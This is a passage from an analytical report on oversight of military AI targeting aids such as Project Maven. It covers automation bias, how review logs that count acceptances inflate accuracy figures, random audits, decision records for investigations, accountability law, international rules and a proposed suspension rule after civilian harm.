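Patriot crews in 2003 had a base-rate problem like the launcher detector's. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alerts along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would have been wrong. The Army had trained its crews to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack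 but not conditions with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Reports of these problems had reached the Army before anyone died. In 1992 Hawley drafted a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode. By his account, his warnings had no effect. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything. Hawley has an interest in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board independently found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

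A feedback loop therefore needs a recipient who is both able and required to respond. After the deaths, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire, included similar incidents in training and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

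### When acceptance counts as accuracy

Developers can also receive a steady stream of wrong feedback from a system when they treat an operator's acceptance of a recommendation as evidence that the recommendation was correct.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers accept all 900 correct ones. The table compares careful reviewers, who catch 60 of the errors, with tired ones, who catch 20.

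| | Careful reviewers | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy according to the log | 94% | 98% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The model is the same in both columns, but it looks better when the reviewers do worse. If *a* is the model's true accuracy and *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, then:

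accuracy in the log = 1 − (1 − *a*) × *c*

If reviewers catch nothing, the log shows 100 per cent. The log can also hide progress. If developers raise the true accuracy to 95 per cent and careful reviewers catch 60 per cent of the remaining errors, the log will show 97 per cent, which is lower than the tired reviewers' figure for the old model.

Reviewers who reject correct advice make the model look less accurate in the log, which can cancel out the effect of the errors they miss. If a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers catch 60 of them but also reject 40 correct recommendations, the log shows 90 per cent accuracy. This matches the model's true accuracy, although 40 of the accepted recommendations are wrong.

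If a trainer then tells operators that the model is 98 per cent accurate, they have reason to check less, and the false figure rises again. If developers retrain the model on the recommendations that the tired reviewers accepted, about 8 per cent of its new examples will be wrong, compared with 4 per cent from the careful reviewers. The retrained model may repeat those errors more consistently. The log also omits launchers that the model never flagged, because there was no recommendation to accept.

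Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, observed the first step of this process in an experiment with 410 online workers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions. Some worked alone and others saw a language model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them and generally felt more confident. The model then scored significantly better against their labels than against the labels of people who had worked alone. Using the majority view of five people for each excerpt didn't prevent this, because all five had seen the same suggestions. The experiment shows that a model's suggestions can raise its score by influencing the people whose labels are used to evaluate it, but because the task was subjective, it can't show how many of the adopted labels were wrong.

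Adding a second reviewer helps little if both have seen the model's label. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for data labelling, points out that when reviewers share a bias, standard methods can mistake their agreement for strong evidence that a label is right.

### Auditing a sample

The most direct remedy is to have someone check a random sample without seeing the model's label or the analyst's decision. In the tired reviewers' case, an auditor could take 200 of the 980 accepted recommendations and establish from other evidence what each object was. About 16 of the 200 would be wrong, or 8 per cent, which implies about 78 errors among all 980. Adding the 20 errors that the reviewers rejected gives about 98 errors in 1,000 recommendations, so the model is about 90 per cent accurate and the reviewers catch about a fifth of its mistakes.

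The audit thus measures over-reliance as well as accuracy, which neither the log nor the staffing figures from Scarlet Dragon could do. With 200 cases, the share of errors caught could plausibly be from about 15 to 30 per cent, which is precise enough to tell tired reviewers from careful ones. At ten minutes per case, the work would take about 33 hours.

Missed targets are harder to audit. In the region where only about one in 440 unflagged objects is a launcher, a sample of 200 would probably contain none. Exercises with hidden launchers are an easier way to measure how often launchers are missed.

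The auditors' answers also have to come from a source other than the model's training data. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without an AI trained on the labels of a public collection. The students' scores against that collection's labels rose from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent with the AI's help. A radiologist and two trainees then classified the X-rays without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers. The students' scores against these new classifications rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

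The panel was uncertain too. Its members often disagreed and eventually classed 23 of the 50 X-rays as indeterminate, so the second comparison uses only 27 images. Military auditors will face the same difficulty with blurred pictures. They should be able to answer "can't tell", and their report should give the number of those answers separately. If auditors must always choose between "launcher" and "bus", the accuracy figure will look precise but depend partly on guesses.

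### Why ground truth is scarce in war

Better pictures can often help an auditor settle whether a vehicle was a launcher, but someone usually has to go to a building to find out who was in it. The Intercept (2020) describes an unpublished Pentagon study of strikes in Afghanistan. In 90 per cent of the cases the study analysed, the initial assessment from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found. "No civilian harm seen" is therefore weak evidence that a recommendation was sound, although the 90 per cent figure applies only to the cases analysed, not to all strikes.

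Ground visits depend on having forces nearby. Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian harm, told PBS that the 100,000 US troops in Afghanistan had acted as sensors who could go to a site and find out what had happened. In Iraq and Syria, the military did not have that information. Residents' reports could have provided some of it, but The New York Times found that the military had dismissed many allegations of civilian casualties with little evaluation. Its reporters visited a sample of sites and found hundreds of uncounted deaths.

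A military's decisions also affect what it can learn. If a commander strikes a suspected launcher, the wreckage may reveal what it was, but if an analyst rejects the label, the vehicle drives away and nobody learns whether the rejection was right. A log of strike results will therefore contain some evidence of over-reliance but almost none of algorithm aversion. A unit could correct part of this imbalance by using a drone to follow a random sample of rejected vehicles until someone could identify them.

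All of this takes people and aircraft from other work. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, says that assessing harm after strikes helps forces learn, but that people sometimes treat it as secondary to preventing harm. Annett and Giordano expect the pressure for speed to tempt militaries to skip continuous evaluation, a temptation that will be strongest when the log shows 98 per cent.

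### Fast updates and retesting

Once developers have confirmed a fault, they must decide how long to test the repair. Delay can kill people, as it did at Dhahran. The Defense Innovation Board (2019), another Pentagon advisory body, called slow software delivery a leading source of risk to the department because it keeps useful tools from troops. Lord and Patt write in *Compiling Advantage* that a new block of software for the F-35 fighter can take years to plan, test and deliver. But a hurried update can introduce new errors, and users may not understand what has changed.

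Kahn and colleagues' report on automation bias includes a civilian example of the second problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because its driver-assistance controls might not prevent misuse, and sent out new software with more alerts. Drivers received no training on the update, only a written summary they could ignore. Four months later, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the software and the update. So even an update meant to reduce over-reliance needs testing to see whether people behave differently afterwards. The same applies to the changes Palantir made to Maven after the Minab strike.

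How long developers should test an update depends partly on how quickly people in the field would notice a bad one. Suppose a known fault causes two serious errors a day. Developers have a repair, but it has a 10 per cent chance of containing a new fault that would cause 30 errors a day. A ten-day test would find the new fault, but the old one would cause 20 errors in the meantime. If developers release the repair at once and users would take five days to notice the new fault, the expected number of errors is 0.1 × 30 × 5 = 15, so immediate release is better. If users would take ten days, the expected number is 30, so testing first is better.

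Frequent software updates are safest when feedback from the field is fast and accurate. If an update introduces a fault and developers measure the system's performance by how often tired reviewers accept its outputs, the log may still look excellent while the fault causes harm. A military that wants to release software every two weeks needs to audit samples of those outputs at least that often.

Some testing can also happen quickly. Kessel Run's engineers tested fixes before release even during an evacuation, and MORSE's tests were part of Maven's 90-day cycle. But Hawley writes that traditional programmes rarely have the time or money to retest a system, because their managers concentrate on schedule and cost. A fixed retesting budget, set aside before development starts, would be harder to spend on something else.

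Operators can often reduce the risk from a faulty system before new software arrives. A commander can restrict its use the same day, which gives developers more time to test the repair. At Dhahran, an order to restart the computer at set intervals would probably have kept the tracking accurate until the patch arrived.

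## Records, investigations and accountability after use

If a military updates its detector every two weeks, it will have replaced the software several times before anyone finishes investigating a strike. Investigators can see what the analyst saw only if the system saved it at the time.

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had played a part, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). The command may have kept no record of AI's role, failed to find the record, or preferred not to discuss it. The military did not concede until late 2024 that two civilians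 had "more likely than not" died, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

### What to record

Suppose analysts identify a vehicle as a launcher, a commander approves a strike on it, and it turns out to have been a bus. The table lists what investigators would need to reconstruct the decision.

| What to record | Example | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
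| Software version and settings | Detector 4.2, alerts above a score of 70% | Whether testers had covered this version, and who set the threshold |
| Input data, source and age | Drone picture from 18:40 that day | Whether the software worked from old or false information |
| Output as displayed | "Launcher, 91%", with no warning about dusk | What the analyst could have known |
| Time spent and data opened | Picture open for 25 seconds, radar data not opened | Whether the analyst checked the label |
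| Changes | Supervisor shortened "probable launcher" to "launcher" | Where a caveat disappeared |
| Approvals and orders | Three names, and a rule requiring one independent source | Who decided, and what they had orders to do |

Militaries are most likely to neglect records of commanders' orders, because these are stored in a different system from the logs of analysts' clicks. Without the orders, an investigator could see that an analyst spent 25 seconds on a picture but not that a commander had demanded 100 targets by midnight.

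The system has to save each output exactly as it appeared, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone investigates. The military's contract should also require the supplier to keep a working copy of each version. Limited storage is a weak reason not to save the outputs. At five megabytes per record, 1,000 recommendations a day would take up five gigabytes daily, though full video would need much more.

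IAPS wants the Pentagon to preserve the written reasoning that language models produce, along with the logs. This is worth doing because the reasoning may have persuaded the analyst. But the reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer, so investigators should treat it as evidence of what the analyst read and look elsewhere for the cause of a machine error.

### Telling the causes apart

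Investigators can test for machine error by rerunning the saved version of the software on the saved picture. If the picture was recent and clear enough to show a bus, and the detector again labels the bus a launcher, the detector was wrong. In a data error, the software handles its input correctly but the input is false, as with the database entry for the school in Minab. Correcting the entry and rerunning the software would show whether the recommendation changes.

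To test for automation bias, investigators could show the picture to 40 other analysts, half of them with the detector's label and half without. Suppose 12 of the 20 who see the label report the bus as a launcher, but only two of the other 20 do. If the label never makes anyone more accurate on this picture, about ten of the 12 who erred with the label would have been right without it. Automation bias would then be the likely explanation for the original analyst's mistake, but the test can't prove that it caused that particular mistake. The test also doesn't reproduce the fatigue and noise of the original shift.

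Command policy is the main cause if the analyst followed orders that let too many errors through. The saved orders and alert threshold would show this. Causes can also combine, for example when a detector mislabels a bus and an analyst accepts the label after a commander has removed the second check.

Investigators who know the bus was full of passengers will find the warning signs obvious. To guard against this hindsight bias, they can review 50 other decisions the unit made that week. If half took less than 25 seconds, the analyst was working at the unit's normal pace, and investigators should ask the commander why the unit works that fast.

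A 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha shows how little "the AI found the target" explains. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was concluding that the people in it were a threat. Outsiders don't know what evidence, if any, supported that conclusion. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

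An investigation can stop too early. If a strike kills civilians even though personnel followed procedures, the procedures themselves need investigating. A Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 drone strike in Somalia, published by The Intercept (2023), acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. The available account does not suggest that AI was involved.

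### Who can see the record

Commanders need enough detail to fix a problem, courts need evidence about a particular decision, legislators need to know whether the rules work, and the public needs to know what its armed forces do. A military that is fully transparent to its own investigators may still tell everyone else nothing.

| Audience | What secrecy can withhold | What contractors' interests can withhold |
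|---|---|---|
| Commanders and military investigators | Intelligence for which they lack clearance | Training data and the supplier's internal test results |
| Courts | The intelligence behind a target, and whether AI played a part | Source code, as a trade secret |
| Legislatures | Facts that members may hear only in closed briefings | Contract terms and early knowledge of faults |
| The public | Which strikes used AI, error rates and the findings of inquiries | Most of what the company does not choose to publish |

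Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who learned that a detector fails at dusk would move its launchers at dusk. But an enemy would gain very little from knowing how many AI-assisted strikes took place in a past year, and Shabibi notes that the figure for Iraq and Syria is still classified.

US courts have been reluctant to examine targeting decisions. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to hear a claim by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998, ruling that the choice of target was a political question. Congress is therefore the main outside check, but it depends heavily on what the Pentagon tells it. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

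The Pentagon has been publishing less. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Experts have urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share as much with the public as it did under its old name, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

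Internal oversight is also limited. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. At that time the department had 378 reported uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Pentagon leaves most of the implementation to the services and agencies, which makes it harder to say who should have caught a problem.

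### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator is blamed for what a system did, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 partly fits the idea. The software detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road more than five seconds before impact, but did not correctly identify her or predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US crash investigators criticised both the driver and Uber's safety management, including its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent about the automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Calling her a scapegoat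 would be wrong because she had been careless, but the people who designed a job in which carelessness was likely faced no charges.

The public seems to judge such cases similarly. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. People put more of the blame on whichever one had erred when only one had, but reduced the machine's share when both had.

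Military law could produce the same pattern. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, concludes that a war-crimes prosecution is unlikely because it would require proof of intent and knowledge. It considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military code, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

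An Article 92 charge is easiest to bring against someone with a specific written duty, such as an officer assigned to check the age of the target data. It is harder to bring against whoever cut the checking staff or set an impossible deadline, since they may not have broken a particular rule. According to Just Security, Article 92 also covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not reach a civilian intelligence analyst or a Palantir engineer. A military lawyer who reviewed the target would have seen the same outdated classification as everyone else, which Just Security takes as a sign of systemic failure.

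IAPS recommends naming a person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend force. This would satisfy the "tracing" condition, but naming a junior officer who has three minutes to decide and no access to the source data would only settle in advance who takes the blame. The named person should have the power to refuse the strike, and enough time and information to judge when to use it. The decision record can show afterwards whether they had that power, time and information.

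### Whether accountability reduces errors

The threat of blame might still be useful if it made people check more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They gave 181 students a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes recommended actions that other instruments contradicted. Four groups were each accountable for one thing: overall performance, accuracy, response speed, or keeping a marker on a moving target. A fifth group was not accountable for anything.

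Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors. Such errors were common in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which used a similar task. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events, while students whose aid failed to announce those events responded correctly to only 59 per cent of them.

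A military that counts targets per shift is holding its analysts accountable for speed, and on this evidence it should not expect that to reduce over-reliance. To hold them accountable for accuracy, it needs ground truth, which the random audits described earlier can provide. An analyst who knows that an auditor will ask about five of the day's 100 labels, chosen at random, has a reason to check all of them. These audits can also take place before an error kills anyone.

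The results for professionals are less encouraging. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling some of them they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Most pilots presumably feel responsible for their aircraft already, so an instruction would have less effect on them. With only 25 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

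Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability helps explain such mixed results. They concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know about it before they decide, don't know what answer their audience wants, and expect questions about how they reached the decision. An analyst whose commander obviously wants more targets knows which answer the commander wants. An investigation that begins only after a disaster comes too late to affect the decisions that led to it, and tends to focus on the outcome.

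Research suggests that sharing responsibility with a machine can make people check its work less carefully. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch had 42 people inspect pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of them saw boards that a robot had already checked. When the robot missed some defects late in the task, this group found an average of 3.3 of them, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. They may have made less effort because they shared responsibility, but they may also have come to trust the robot because it had been reliable until then.

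People can also follow a machine to protect themselves from blame. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If a military board reacted the same way, an officer who made a mistake by overruling Maven would be in more trouble than one who made a mistake by following it. Stricter punishment would then encourage officers to follow the software. To avoid this, investigators would have to ask the same questions about accepted and rejected recommendations.

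No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned serving targeting staff to different kinds of accountability. The best available guess is that regularly questioning staff about their accuracy and methods does more good than punishing them severely after a rare disaster.

### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09, the most prominent American rule, binds the US military and requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers some functions that overlap with decision support, such as software in a weapon that points out possible targets to its operator. But IAPS notes that it does not cover separate systems that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or rank courses of action. The directive can therefore cover a gunner's sight but not Maven, even though Maven may have selected the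 gunner's target.

Congress may close this gap. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence target development and planning. The bill is only a proposal, and extending the policy would not by itself create a duty to keep the records listed above.

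The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to decision support. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that the AI office define who is responsible for what in the forum meant to resolve such issues. The January 2026 AI strategy emphasized speed and directed the department to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses.

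The 2023 Political Declaration covers all kinds of military AI and is not legally binding. It calls for training against automation bias and for documentation that is "transparent to and auditable by" states' "relevant defense personnel". This provides for transparency within the chain of command, but not to courts or the public.

Britain's JSP 936 is a directive that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024 for its own organisation. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and requires senior officers to be named as responsible for the ethical use of AI. But it is internal policy rather than statute, so a bereaved family could not enforce it in court.

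A UN group of government experts has drafted elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to do so "without prejudging its nature". Drafts included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. In September 2026 the group adopted its final text, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

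The review conference in November did not authorise those negotiations, because the United States, Russia and others opposed them and the conference decides by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether it should be binding. Even a binding instrument might not cover Maven, since the UN's definition covers systems that both select and attack targets.

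The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government set up, has a broader subject. Its expert advice to states and companies, *Responsible by Design* (2025), calls for building legal and ethical compliance into systems from the earliest stage of development and throughout the lifecycle. Two of its commissioners, Michael Horowitz and Jeroen van den Hoven, and one adviser, Ingvild Bode, also produced work described earlier, so the report's agreement with that work is not independent support for it.

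| Rule or text | Status in late 2026 | Covers a separate system like Maven? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force within the US military | No |
| House committee's 2027 defence bill | Proposal | Yes |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Voluntary commitment | Yes |
| UK JSP 936 | In force within the UK Ministry of Defence | Yes, if the UK ministry uses it |
| UN expert group's text | Draft, with its legal form undecided | Probably not |
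| GC REAIM report | Advice | Yes |

Militaries are still bound by existing law where these texts do not apply. Just Security points out that militaries must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use, and that states must investigate credible allegations of serious violations. These obligations do not specify what a targeting platform must log, so an investigator may be legally required to find out what happened but lack the data to do so.

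### What outsiders can learn from strike counts

When a military does not publish its findings, outsiders can supply feedback by counting strikes and deaths. Airwars did this for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026.

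| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

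Other changes at about the same time could each have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI. President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more contractors.

It is also unclear how much anyone in Somalia used Maven. Lawfare recounts that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. If it stayed disconnected for long, it can't have caused much of the increase. The death counts are disputed too. According to The Intercept (2020), Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia as of early 2020, although its own documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 that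 alleged at least 18.

The figures don't show that Maven killed more civilians, but they weaken confident claims that it made strikes more precise. A large improvement should have been visible in the rate per strike unless the looser rules cancelled it out. Airwars could draw much stronger conclusions if the Pentagon disclosed which strikes used AI. Analysts could then compare assisted and unassisted strikes in the same months, under the same rules, though they would still have to consider that operators may have turned to AI in the harder cases.

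Congress could demand that list. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that covered accountability and civilian protection. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so members could not question the people who hold the records. The commission does not write legislation, so its findings matter only if other committees take them up.

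### A mandatory pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson proposes a stronger response, a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. Under such a rule, the deaths at Minab would have led to a suspension in March. Instead, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record that month, while its investigation was still under way.

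The main advantage of barring a commander from using the software until reviewers finish their inquiry is that it would give the military a reason to investigate quickly. At present, an unfinished inquiry has no consequences for the commander. Good decision records would also become very valuable, because they would help reviewers finish sooner.

Commanders would have serious objections to a suspension rule. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so a broad suspension might halt a campaign or leave troops exposed to launchers that nobody had time to find by hand. An enemy could try to trigger the rule by fabricating evidence or placing civilians beside its weapons. The software also may not be at fault. Lawfare argues that the fault at Minab lay in the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, and that process would continue during a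 suspension.

A pause could kill more civilians if staff worked less accurately without the software. Suppose a command using AI carries out 200 strikes in two weeks and 2 per cent of them, or four, hit the wrong target. Working by hand, staff get 3 per cent wrong but can prepare only 60 strikes, so about two hit the wrong target. The pause halves the number of wrong strikes but leaves 140 targets unstruck, some of which may later fire missiles. If the command still insists on 200 strikes, six will hit the wrong target, or more if the staff are exhausted. The rule therefore protects civilians only if commanders accept fewer strikes while it applies.

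Hudson borrows the idea from software companies, which set an "error budget" for a service. But when a service exceeds its budget, the company stops releasing new versions and usually keeps the service running. The military equivalent would be to freeze updates and stop giving the system to new units until reviewers had found the cause. Commanders would find that much easier to accept, though it would not prevent existing users from repeating the error.

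A narrower suspension would deal with most of the objections. After Minab, Central Command could have stopped strikes on buildings from old target lists until someone had checked a recent image of each one, while still using Maven to find missile launchers that were about to fire. Someone outside the command would have to judge whether the evidence of harm was credible and decide when the suspension ended, because a commander short of targets has a strong incentive to decide that the problem is fixed. The Red Cross has similarly recommended that militaries retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality, but it leaves the decision to each military.
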